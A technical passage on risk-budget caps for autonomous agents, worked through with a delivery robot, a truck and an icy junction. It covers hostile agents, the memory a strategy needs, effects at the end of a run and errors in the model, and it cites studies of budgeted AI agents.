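Each crossing between the cars adds 0.001 to the delivery robot's responsibility. With a cap of 0.01, the robot can cross this way ten times, and after that it must always use the footbridge. The probability of an accident is then just under 0.01 over any number of days. Over 1,000 days, the robot saves at most ten minutes instead of nearly 17 hours.

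Once the agent has used up its budget, it can take only the safest actions, whatever their drawbacks. The robot would have to use the footbridge even if crossing between the cars would allow it to deliver urgent medicine. A cap for one outcome can therefore cause another kind of harm. The agent has to consider what it might need the budget for later, rather than use it on the first ten opportunities to save a minute.

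The cost also depends on how random choices count against the cap. With a cap of 0.02, the truck can keep its earlier strategy of taking the slow road 40% of the time if each road's avoidable risk is weighted by the probability of choosing it, since 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If the full risk of the road it actually takes counts, the slow road is over the cap, so the truck has to try the fast road and pay the toll on every trip. Both versions keep the avoidable risk at or below 0.02.

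In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) measured how much authority a budget gave to AI agents that managed databases, refunds, and retail and airline bookings. In all four settings, a small budget blocked most of the actions that needed approval, and the larger the budget, the more it allowed. The budget needed to release half of the agents' authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a factor of 22. In a live test with three language models and a real database, the small budget prevented all losses. The models differed in how often they proposed further actions after a refusal.

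A designer can loosen the limit by adding to the budget over time. Huang and colleagues do this with the bound ρ₀ + δ*T*, where ρ₀ is the initial budget, δ is the amount added per step and *T* is the number of steps. With another 0.00001 a day, the robot could cross between the cars once every 100 days without ever running out of budget. But the bound would then reach 1 after about 100,000 days. The designer has to choose between limiting the total risk and limiting how fast it grows.

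### When other agents are hostile

So far, the model has treated everything outside the agent as chance. If other agents may be hostile, let *M*(*s*) be the lowest upper bound on the probability of the outcome that the agent can guarantee from state *s*, whatever the others do. The charge for a choice is the highest expected value of *M* at the next step that the others' actions could produce, minus *M*(*s*).

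The previous argument still works, but gives an inequality. At each step, the average value of *M* rises by at most the charge, because the others can't do worse than the worst case. If the total charge never exceeds *B*, the probability of the outcome is at most *M*(*s*₀) + *B*, where *s*₀ is the initial state. This holds over any horizon and for any strategy the other agents use, including one that adapts to what has happened.

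At the icy junction, not braking could make a crash certain, so it gives the first vehicle a responsibility of 0.8 and the second 0.4. When agents move simultaneously, an agent's responsibility must depend on the probabilities with which it chooses its actions, not on the action it ends up taking. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin guarantees a mismatch probability of 0.5 and should bear no responsibility. If responsibility depended on the side that came up, the player would bear 0.5 every time.

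For each decision, this charge equals Heitzig and Hiller's minimax measure, so it is just as pessimistic. A cap on these worst-case charges limits the risk that an agent adds to its own best guarantee, but not its share of a risk that everyone could have avoided by cooperating, which Mu and Najib's degree measures. In the earlier deer example, evading incurs no charge, because the vehicle can't guarantee a crash probability below 0.6. But if the deer is an agent that always moves, continuing would have been perfectly safe, and the vehicle's degree of responsibility is 0.6.

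### Memory

The delivery robot can't apply the cap with a memoryless strategy, because it has to stop crossing between the cars after the tenth time. With such a strategy, it can only cross between them with a fixed probability each day. For a limit of 0.01 over 1,000 days, that probability can be about 1%. But over a million days, the same strategy would almost certainly cause an accident. The only memoryless strategy that satisfies the limit over every horizon is to use the footbridge every day.

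The solution is to add the remaining budget to the state, just as one can add the number of remaining steps. Schmid and colleagues also enlarge the state, because a limit on the failure probability of a whole run depends on everything that happened in it. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, prove that strategies that don't track the remaining budget can be worse than necessary when the model may be wrong. The best final action can depend on how much of the required total the agent has already collected, which the original state doesn't include.

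This makes the model larger. If the planner rounds every charge up to a multiple of *B*/100, the remaining budget has 101 possible values and the model has up to 101 times as many states. Rounding up keeps the guarantee but wastes some of the budget.

### The end of the run

Many of the frameworks use finite runs and ignore what happens afterwards. Suppose the bridge reopens one step after the run ends. Removing all ten bolts then adds no responsibility, because the bridge cannot collapse during the run. To prevent this, the model can assign each final state the lowest probability that the outcome will still occur later, instead of 1 or 0. This requires an estimate of what happens beyond the horizon, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that the outcome cannot occur after the run.

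Dividing a long task into several runs creates a similar problem. If the delivery robot gets a new budget of 0.01 every month, it can cross between the cars ten times a month. If it does so for ten years, the probability of an accident is about 0.70. Each run should start with what remains of the original budget instead of a new one.

### Errors in the model

The charges are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. Suppose the model's probability for any event can be wrong by up to ε at each step. The agent then underestimates each expected value of *m* by at most ε, so over *T* steps the true probability of the outcome can exceed the calculated bound by up to *T*ε. With an error of 0.0001 and a cap of 0.01, the probability could be 0.11 above the calculated minimum after 1,000 steps. After 10,000 steps, the bound would exceed 1 and so would no longer limit the probability.

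One response is to treat the errors as if an opponent had chosen them and calculate the charges for the worst model that could be true. The cap then holds over any horizon, but the baseline rises because the uncertainty now counts as unavoidable risk. If even the footbridge might have a 0.0001 risk of an accident per day, the lowest risk that the robot can guarantee over 1,000 days is about 0.095.

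A strategy may stay within its limit when the model's errors are fixed but not when they can change during the run. Ganguly and Ghosh describe a strategy that exactly satisfies its limit in the first case but violates it if the errors can depend on what has happened so far. Guarding against changing errors is safer and fits the step-by-step calculation, but it is more cautious than necessary if the real environment is fixed but unknown.

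An agent can also narrow down the possible models as it learns. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (2026) proposes a planner that keeps a set of models consistent with its observations. It accepts a plan only if the probability of failure is within the budget under every model in the set, and it chooses the accepted plan with the highest worst-case chance of success. If no plan passes, it chooses the least risky continuation. The set contains the true model only with high probability, so the budget does not cover all the risk. Calculations of this kind also cannot assign the agent responsibility for an outcome that is missing from all its models.
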